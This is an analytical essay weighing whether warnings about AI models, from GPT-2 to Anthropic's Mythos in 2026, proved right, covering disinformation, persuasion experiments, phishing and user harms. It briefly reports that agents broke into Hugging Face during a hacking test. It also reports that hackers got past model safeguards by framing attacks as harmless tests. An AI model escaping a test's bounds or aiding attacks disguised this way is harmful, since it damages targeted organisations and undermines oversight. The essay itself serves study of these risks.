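Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that people should worry about the harms AI was already doing, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, instead of the end of humanity. The technology writer Ed Zitron made the same complaint in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (September 2026) about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic with a warning that laboratories were racing to build systems they could not control. Zitron objected that Coxon had never mentioned the suicides and mass shootings in which ChatGPT had allegedly played a part, or the gas turbines that power a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI and pollute Black communities nearby. He also quoted a Fortune journalist, Emily Forlini, who noted that Coxon had named no project to shut down and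 proposed no law. That criticism is fair if a warning is expected to name a specific harm.

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents, which are models that operate software on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zitron's best argument is that if people describe this as an AI acting of its own accord, nobody at OpenAI has to answer for it. He is right that somebody should. But software that its developer failed to contain is roughly what Coxon was worried about, so the incident is a poor example of an imaginary danger distracting from a real one.

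People can care about both catastrophe and other harms. Marcus listed delusions, suicides and mass disinformation alongside the risks of Mythos. Talk of catastrophe may crowd out attention to other harms, but showing this would require comparing press coverage, research funding or legislation over time, not just noting what one man left out of his interviews.

Other critics suspect that the companies want to shut out competitors. In October 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models. A licence or an audit burdens a small firm much more than a large one, and a ban on downloadable weights would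 remove the free alternatives. Bode adds in *Selling You The End Of The World* that executives want to write the rules themselves, and that such rules would do little for workers or privacy.

OpenAI did consider ways to hold back rivals. In October 2022, Altman emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, which Willison (2026) reproduces, came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It supports LeCun and Ng's view of the motive but contradicts their view of the method, because Altman was proposing to undercut competitors by giving a model away.

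The capture theory also doesn't explain why academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no product to protect, signed the extinction statement. LeCun, by contrast, worked for a company that gave away its model weights and stood to lose from restrictions. The critics also disagree about what the fear achieves. Bode thinks it brings in regulation that suits the companies, whereas the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article arguing that it helps them avoid regulation. Companies may want different things at different times, but if both more regulation and less would confirm the theory, it helps little in judging a particular warning.

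Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, gives a better reason for caution. In a retrospective that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that governments rarely give back a power once they have it, so people should be extremely careful about using imagined future risks to justify policies now. His argument holds even if everyone who issues a warning is sincere.

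### Slow adoption and existing defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more careful sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their comparisons include electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. Organisations have to rearrange work and train people before they can benefit from a new tool, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect even a sudden advance in a laboratory to change the world over years or decades, which leaves time to adapt.

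Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Mail filters, browser protections and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it.

GPT-2 illustrates the gap between ability and harm. By November 2019 programmers had connected it to Reddit and the chat service Discord, where many malicious groups organise. Solaiman and colleagues still saw minimal immediate risk, because building such tools into a working operation takes time and the model needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing template messages reliably. Karpf was more dismissive of GPT-3 in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, writing that two years after its launch its only use was as material for think pieces about how remarkable it was.

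In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and millions of people started using a close relative of GPT-3 through a simple web page. If only inconvenience prevents misuse, a single product can remove that obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues had seen this weakness in the argument three years earlier. They called an easy public interface for producing text at scale a substantial threat whose arrival was hard to predict, and compared it with the app that let unskilled people make deepfakes.

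Some people can also adopt AI faster than others. A hospital has to test new software, train its staff and worry about lawsuits, while a gang of extortionists doesn't. If the gang uses a model to find a flaw in the hospital's network, the hospital has to respond quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a stronger case against predictions of sudden economic upheaval than against warnings about hacking, where a few early adopters could do a great deal of damage. They do expect AI to help defenders as well. Anthropic was trying to give defenders that help when it let companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Mythos Preview before the public could have it.

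### Mythos and the value of outside tests

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Marcus bet that it was "probably not as bad as they say". He referred readers to a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, for the reasons. The security specialist he quoted did not doubt some of the results, but said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what part humans had played. The specialist expected a public release to bring some advances, though far fewer than Anthropic seemed to imply. One of Marcus's readers asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

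Anthropic offered more evidence that outsiders could check, though the comparison is natural. The Decoder describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Programmers can reproduce a flaw like that whatever they think of Anthropic's motives. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been mostly rubbish but had suddenly improved. He was describing AI tools in general, so his remark is better evidence of the trend than of any claim about Mythos.

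Confirmed flaws don't settle the specialist's questions, though. A list of successes leaves out how many false alarms came with them and how much human work it took to tell the two apart. It also leaves out what the same experts would have found with older tools and the same budget, which is the comparison needed to measure uplift.

Knowing a company's motive does not fill these gaps. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes the company profits so much from alarm that it would issue a warning 90% of the time whether the model was dangerous or not. The outsider should then ignore the warning, which leaves the chance at 10%, not zero. Concluding from the company's motive that the model must be safe is as bad a mistake as simply believing the warning.

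Suppose an independent laboratory has a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, it would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and nine of the 90 safe ones. If it flags this model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 50%, whether or not the company was sincere. People can be sincere and self-interested at once, a point that New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made about Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who both gained attention by talking about an AI apocalypse and may well have believed in it.

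A test is only this useful if the testers can choose their own methods and publish what they find. OpenAI's partners lacked that freedom with GPT-2, since the company could refuse, on safety grounds, to let them publish.

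## The case that the warnings were right, or right too early

People who defend OpenAI's caution in 2019 mostly start from the fact that a laboratory often has to decide what to do with a model before anyone has good evidence about it. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now the head of Anthropic, insisted that the world needed time to prepare for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI wanted that time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

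### When delay is worth its cost

Delaying a release is worthwhile when

p × H × r > c

Here p is the chance that the model does harm if the developer releases it immediately, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of that harm that the delay prevents, and c is the loss from the delay, including the research and products that people go without.

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million. Delaying its release would cost $1 million, so the delay is worthwhile if it averts more than 10% of the expected damage. Two people who agree about how dangerous the model is can still disagree about whether to delay. Someone who thinks a delay would avert 20% of the damage expects it to save $2 million and should wait, while someone who thinks it would avert 5% expects it to save $500,000 and should publish.

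Much of the GPT-2 dispute was like this. The academics who called the model nothing special were disputing p and H. But Howard was sure people would use it maliciously and still did not know whether OpenAI should release it. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, expected a copy to be online within a few months. He also admitted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from the model could build their own. So a critic and a defender could agree that the danger was real and that copies were coming, but disagree about how much a delay of a few months would help.

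Zelikman hoped lawmakers would use the months gained by withholding the model. But if withholding it also hampers people building defences, as Howard feared, the delay slows both sides and r shrinks.

Withholding GPT-2 may even have been counterproductive. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark suspected in 2024 that OpenAI had provoked other groups into building and publishing similar models to prove it wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if the company had released GPT-2. But some groups followed OpenAI's example. GROVER is one of the models Clark cites, yet its developers also held back their large versions at first. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that the start-up AI21 Labs had published only a smaller version of its own text generator, about the size of the GPT-2 versions then public.

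For Claude Mythos Preview, r was probably higher at first, because few organisations could afford to build anything similar. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expects many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. Smaller public models could already do some of what Mythos did. The security company Aisle used them to reproduce many of Anthropic's published examples, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). But Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media in July that Mythos stood out for turning flaws into working attacks at scale, not for finding them, and that no downloadable model came close to matching it.

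That advantage didn't last long. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic has an interest in making downloadable rivals look dangerous, and the security firm Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems.

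Even a delay that kept ahead of attackers would prevent little harm unless defenders used those months to repair flaws, and in the first two they fell far behind. By mid-June Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. The maintainers first had to separate dangerous flaws from harmless ones.

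### A rehearsal for stronger models

Another defence accepts that GPT-2 may have been harmless. Zelikman called it a "toy example" and argued that researchers should work out their rules on a low-stakes case before a dangerous one arrived. On this view, withholding GPT-2 was worthwhile if it changed how developers handled later models, even if little harm occurred in 2019.

The most distinctive practice in GPT-2's rollout, releasing the model in stages from smallest to largest, did not catch on. The Decoder notes that companies came to rely on testing and safeguards instead. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview judged a system too dangerous to release to the public.

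Releasing a model to some groups of users before others has lasted better, and by 2026 even companies that give away their models' weights were doing something like it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai used the time to strengthen its safety controls and warn organisations about flaws in their systems. But Solaiman thinks that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes longer, at least several weeks and sometimes years.

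In 2019 OpenAI itself decided which partners got early access, a weakness that developers have been slower to fix. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board make this choice, so that testers would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering. Five years after that proposal, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and gave it to partners through its own programme.

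It is hard to say how much of this developers owe to GPT-2, since they could also have borrowed the custom of early warning from computer security. The best evidence of a link is that some of the same people were involved, including Amodei and Clark, who both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. But they might have been just as cautious in 2026 without the experience of GPT-2.

### Harm that precautions may have prevented

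A warning can look silly because people heeded it and their precautions prevented the harm. But people can use the same argument to excuse any failed warning, unless there is some case in which nobody took the precaution.

If OpenAI's control over access prevented misuse of its models, misuse should have risen once comparable models were released with downloadable weights, which people could use without any control.

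GPT-2 fails this test. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and the abuses OpenAI had listed still did not become widespread, so the nine months of withholding cannot be what had prevented them. Clark says they all happened eventually, but mostly with much better systems released far later.

GPT-3 is a closer case, because OpenAI never released its weights. In 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI published GPT-J, but at 6 billion parameters it was far smaller than GPT-3. Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked in 2023, is a better comparison, since Meta had reported that even a mid-sized version beat GPT-3 on most tests. More than a year after that leak, Clark wrote that malicious uses had appeared but had mattered less than he expected, and that "the internet still has integrity". He also thought annoying and disruptive uses had grown with simple interfaces such as ChatGPT.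 That is a problem for the prevention argument, because ChatGPT, unlike the leaked LLaMA, had its developer's controls.

But Clark was giving an impression and had no count of cases. A propagandist who runs LLaMA on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed. Still, a large volume of harmful text would have been hard to miss.

The evidence on hacking favours the prevention argument more. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, hackers had used DeepSeek's downloadable model against organisations in 14 countries. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups in China have more than doubled their attacks since they began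 using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it. The wave of AI-assisted attacks described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* came in October, about two months after Z.ai published that model.

This is roughly what one would expect if access controls had been holding hackers back, but too much else changed at the same time to be sure. The models that companies kept on their own servers also improved, and attackers used those too. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America in which hackers used models from Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company, as well as from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The hackers got around some of the safeguards by presenting the attacks as a harmless test. To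 find out how much the access controls prevented, investigators would need to know which model each group of hackers used and what the group could have done without it.

Moonshot tried a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by early November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed data about hacking from the training material but kept general coding skills. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the model still scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking benchmark. Strong programming ability may provide most of the skills needed for hacking, even without specific training. If so, this kind of precaution will be less effective than developers who want to give away capable models would hope.

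### Right direction, wrong date

Looking back on GPT-2, Clark thinks OpenAI foresaw the right abuses but got their timing and severity wrong. OpenAI also missed what he considers probably the most disruptive use of language models so far, people churning out low-grade content to make money. He thinks he and his colleagues went wrong partly because they asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Very few groups had OpenAI's skills, and most people who might misuse a model needed it to be much easier to use.

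He thinks OpenAI should have run an experiment for every misuse on its list, such as impersonation, as it did when it compared synthetic news articles with real ones. He now prefers a few policies that would be good in any future to a set designed for one particular future. He still supports the original announcement's proposal that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He also worried that people, himself included, were making the same sort of confident claims about GPT-4 and Claude 3 in 2024.

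Misjudging the speed of a technology by a few years is a smaller error than misjudging what it can do. Forecasters who warned too early can fairly defend their warning if they said at the time how the harm would happen and it later happened that way. OpenAI's staff partly meet this standard. Clark recalls that when they looked at GPT-2, they were also anticipating the larger models that would follow, and those models did come.

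This defence is worthless if forecasters postpone the predicted disaster after every quiet year. Suppose a forecaster announces every January a 50% chance of disaster within twelve months. If that figure were right, seven quiet years in a row would happen less than 1% of the time, so a disaster in the eighth year would not show that the forecast had been right. If the forecaster had said 10% each year, seven quiet years would happen about 48% of the time and would be weak evidence against the forecast. The warnings about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 mostly came without a date or a probability, so nobody can work out how strongly quiet years count against them.

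Even when the defence succeeds, it supports only the forecast. It doesn't justify withholding the model, because a nine-month delay prevents almost none of the harm that a different model causes five years later. Anyone who wants to defend the decision to withhold the model needs the rehearsal argument.

### False alarms

The usual objection to warning early is that false alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings. In June 2026, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that two months after Anthropic's alarming announcement, the world had not ended, the company's valuation had risen sharply, and anyone could buy the supposedly dangerous model with some guardrails added. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) dates the public release to 9 June.

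Marcus is being a little unfair. Anthropic said in April that it would make models of this class widely available once it had tried out new safeguards on a less risky one, and in November it was still withholding Mythos Preview itself from general release. But most people don't read release plans, and someone who heard in April that a model was too dangerous for the public, then saw a version on sale in June, would have some reason to dismiss the next announcement.

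A sensible policy of caution will produce many false alarms. In the first invented example, the model had a 5% chance of doing harm, so releasing it at once would have been harmless 19 times out of 20, and waiting could still have been correct. But the lost trust is also a cost of delay, so it belongs in c. If it came to $1.5 million, the delay would cost $2.5 million in total, and even the person who expected to save $2 million should publish.

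It is unclear how much GPT-2's staged release damaged trust. Clark remembers it as extremely unpopular, yet plenty of people took Anthropic seriously when it made a similar announcement seven years later. The American government temporarily imposed export controls on the latest versions of Mythos. Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution to be justified this time. He had the security findings to go on, and nobody had such evidence in 2019.

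## Whether generated text brought the predicted disinformation and fraud

In 2019, OpenAI warned that language models could be used for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. GPT-3's developers added several kinds of fraud. Since then, people who want to do these things have gained far better tools than GPT-2, so the harms have had time to appear. Whether they did depends a good deal on what one counts. The amount of machine-written material can grow without changing votes, opinions or bank balances, and it is much easier to measure than those effects.

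### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted that this risk would not materialize, and after that year's elections they reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in elections that Wired had collected worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they report that 39 of the cases involved no attempt to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters.

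They estimated that the fake in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. Most people who wanted to deceive voters didn't use AI. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of an opposition leader's speech so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory.

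Kapoor and Narayanan think demand, not supply, has always limited misinformation. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and they will accept a crude fake if they like its message. Additional fakes therefore compete for the same partisans' attention and convert few opponents. The two largest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, the claim that immigrants were eating pets and the falsehoods about hurricane relief, fit this account. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that neither spread because of AI.

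This is good evidence against the panic about deepfakes, but weaker evidence about the original warnings, which were about text. Journalists notice a faked video of a president, but a machine-written comment looks like any other comment, so a list of known cases will miss most of them. Cost also matters more for text, because a few hundred dollars per fake is very little for one video but adds up to a great deal for ten thousand comments. The man who faked Joe Biden's voice for a robocall in New Hampshire said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Yet PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated it, perhaps because the consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

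### The midterms of 2026

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly and far more heavily. Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in the 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group had called its earlier count of 164 ads an undercount, and by the last weekend of the campaign it had found close to 300.

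AI-generated political ads did arrive in volume, but that doesn't show they changed votes. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money behind the ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Texas, an AI-generated ad from Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won. A Dallas programmer told KPBS that all he remembered about the AI ads he saw was thinking "this is so clearly fake."

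The election results can't show whether the ads worked. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, so Republicans would probably have lost many of those races with any kind of advertising. Judging the ads by wins and losses would also give contradictory answers for Paxton, who lost in November but had won his primary after an AI ad supporting him showed his Republican rival dancing with a Democrat. In March, strategists had told The Straits Times that the ads appeared to be effective (*AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*). To measure an ad's effect, a campaign would have to show it in some randomly chosen districts, leave it out of others, and compare the votes.

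The ads also differed from what OpenAI had feared. Most were the work of named campaigns and their allies, and many were too absurd to fool anyone. *Generative Propaganda*, a September 2025 study of people who make such material, offers an explanation. It found that influencers and consultants make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because hidden fakes carry legal and reputational risks. If this is right, the fear of getting caught limits deception, and that fear could weaken if enforcement did.

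One subtler ad showed a realistic AI-generated Talarico reading out social media posts that he had actually written years earlier, with "AI generated" in small type in a corner. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Wesleyan's researchers describe other ads in which AI only touched up the pictures, so viewers had trouble telling whether anything was false. Many states don't require political ads to disclose their use of AI.

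Voters could also have picked up falsehoods by asking a chatbot, but only 8% of American adults used one for information on the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. He found most answers accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish. Those errors would matter much more if half the electorate relied on chatbots.

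Communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed told CNA that the larger danger is a slow loss of trust, because people who know that fakes exist can dismiss real evidence as fake. He may be right, and election results can't capture that kind of harm. In a University of California San Diego survey, about 61% of Americans said they were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. But this figure measures worry, which the warnings themselves may have helped to produce.

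### Covert operations

OpenAI's threat reports are the best record of what foreign propagandists do with language models, because the company can read their prompts. For the first two years, the propagandists in these reports mostly failed. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped these groups write more and translate better but didn't help with their main problem, getting people to read the results.

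OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations. One posed as ordinary Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. The other produced cartoons about tariffs and bulk comments, some of which harassed Chinese dissidents. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. The operators could evidently produce propaganda and abuse easily, but most of their posts got little or no response.

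An exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI described two further operations, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The first, from Russia, ran a fake think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. It hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, to interview experts and write reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation to rate so high since the company began publishing these reports, because of evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly on its material. The second, from Iran, invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. OpenAI rated it Category Four.

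These are the strongest evidence that the early forecasts about propaganda are starting to come true, but it is hard to say how much language models contributed. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and OpenAI's models did not write everything the two groups published, as Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* notes. Those reports are unreliable because the operators asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for. The material reached an audience through old-fashioned deception of employees and editors. Georgetown's researchers had expected something like this in 2021, when they predicted that GPT-3 would make human operators more productive without replacing them.

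OpenAI also sees only the groups that use its products. It says China's strategy for such work emphasises Chinese models with downloadable weights, and outsiders can study the use of those only through what appears online. Graphika, a network analysis firm, found that three China-linked groups active on X before the midterms drew most of their attention from their own circles. The long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French elections in a single campaign. It used more than 50 fake accounts and more than 150,000 posts on X, and over 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts. American intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts to sway the midterms were minimal overall.

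### Persuasion in an experiment and in a campaign

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 studies did not compare machine-written text with the work of skilled human persuaders under the same conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) filled much of that gap. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

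In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. To help the humans persuade, the researchers offered them prizes of up to £1,000 and recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later round, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

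| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at telling when their partner was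 making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. On average, those who talked to a professional gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

One problem that a campaign faces, and that the experiment removed, is that persuasion fades with time. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the humans' effect, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

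The other problem is getting people to talk, since the participants were paid to sit through the conversation and most voters would close the window. Suppose a campaign messages a million people and 1% stay for a full discussion. Even if every point of opinion meant one extra supporter per hundred people, a generous assumption, the campaign would gain 1,290 supporters at first and keep 190 some months later. A television ad with a tiny effect on each viewer could do better. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness.

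Companies that already run popular chatbots don't have the second problem. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the developer decides which positions its model generates arguments for. The experiment therefore raises more concern about the firms that own the models than about the anonymous propagandists OpenAI had in mind in 2019.

### Phishing, fraud and spam

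Criminals use language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams and other fraud. It is harder to establish whether criminals steal more than they would without the models.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this by sending 101 volunteers one of four kinds of email and counting who clicked the link. Ordinary spam got 12% to click. Emails that a model had researched and written by itself got 54%, the same as emails by human experts, and a model with human help got 56%. With around 25 people in each group, the true figure for the automated emails could easily be 20 points higher or lower, so the exact tie with experts means little, but the gap between 12% and 54% is very unlikely to be chance. Since experts did about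 as well, the model's main contribution is to make personalized emails cheaper to produce, which is close to what OpenAI had warned about. The study counted only clicks, and a real victim would have to take several more steps before losing money.

The rise in reported internet crime losses doesn't show whether language models have increased fraud, though people often cite it as proof. The FBI's annual internet crime reports put victims' reported losses at $3.5 billion in 2019, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Losses grew by about 43% a year in the three years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and about 27% a year in the two years after. The models may still have contributed, since growth might have slowed more without them. The totals also combine crimes in which a better-written email would help with others in which it would make little difference.

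The prediction of volume held up best for spam, though OpenAI mostly failed to foresee the form it would take. Jack Clark named low-grade content made for money as the disruptive use his team had missed. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles through a detector, and classified about half of new articles as machine-written by late 2024. The share then levelled off. The figure is rough, because detectors make mistakes and the sample covers only articles, not everything on the web, but even half that share would be an enormous change since 2019. Far fewer machine-written articles showed up in Google's results, however, so, as with propaganda, people read much less of this material than the count suggests.

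### Harms to the people using the models

The 2019 warnings were about malicious people using text generators to harm others, and they mostly didn't address people who talk to one every night. *Stochastic Parrots* and GPT-4's system card came closer by warning about misplaced trust, but neither predicted how attached some people would become to these models.

The most alarming accounts are allegations in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. In 2024 a Florida mother had made similar claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Neither a complaint nor a settlement establishes what caused a death, but transcripts filed with a complaint can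 show what the chatbot wrote.

OpenAI's own numbers are better evidence of how many people are at risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI was giving that month, this is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to classify. They also don't show how many people the chatbot made worse. In any group of 800 million, many people will be suicidal or psychotic for reasons unrelated to software, and some of them may be better off for having somewhere to turn.

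There is at least one experiment on chatbot dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

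The harm from sexual imagery is easier to establish, because making the picture is itself harmful. Such imagery comes from image generators more than from text models, which partly explains why warnings about GPT-2 left it out. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about political deepfakes, list sexual images made without consent and child abuse material among AI's real dangers. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate could be far off, but even a much lower figure would mean abuse on a huge scale.

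### A verdict on each harm

| Harm | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made political material | Present and large | $187 million of ads in one American election, most of it openly partisan |
| Changed votes | Unmeasured | Election results cannot separate the ads from everything else |
| Covert propaganda and impersonation | Present but small | Most operations found few readers, with one serious exception in 2026 |
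| Abusive posts | Present, extent unmeasured | OpenAI caught operators mass-producing them, but nobody can count the rest |
| Superhuman persuasion | Large in experiments, unmeasured in campaigns | Effects faded, and participants were paid to listen |
| Phishing and fraud | Present, added losses unmeasured | Automated emails matched experts, but losses were already climbing |
| Machine-written web text | Present and large | Roughly half of new articles in one sample, though with fewer readers |
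| Delusions, self-harm and dependence | Present, share caused by chatbots unmeasured | Many users in distress, no good comparison group |
| Sexual imagery without consent | Present and large | Millions of images by one estimate |

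## Whether later models gave dangerous ability in biology and hacking

In 2023 OpenAI found that GPT-4 helped only modestly with weapons and hacking. Developers have made much stronger claims about later models. The claims about biology depend almost entirely on experiments, because no one has publicly confirmed a biological attack in which a language model helped. The evidence on hacking also includes real break-ins, some of which happened by accident during tests.

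### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give them the same task. One group may use only the internet, while the other may also use a language model. Experts then grade both groups' work, ideally without knowing who had the model.

Random assignment stops the more capable volunteers from clustering in one group. The internet-only group is there because much dangerous information was online long before ChatGPT.

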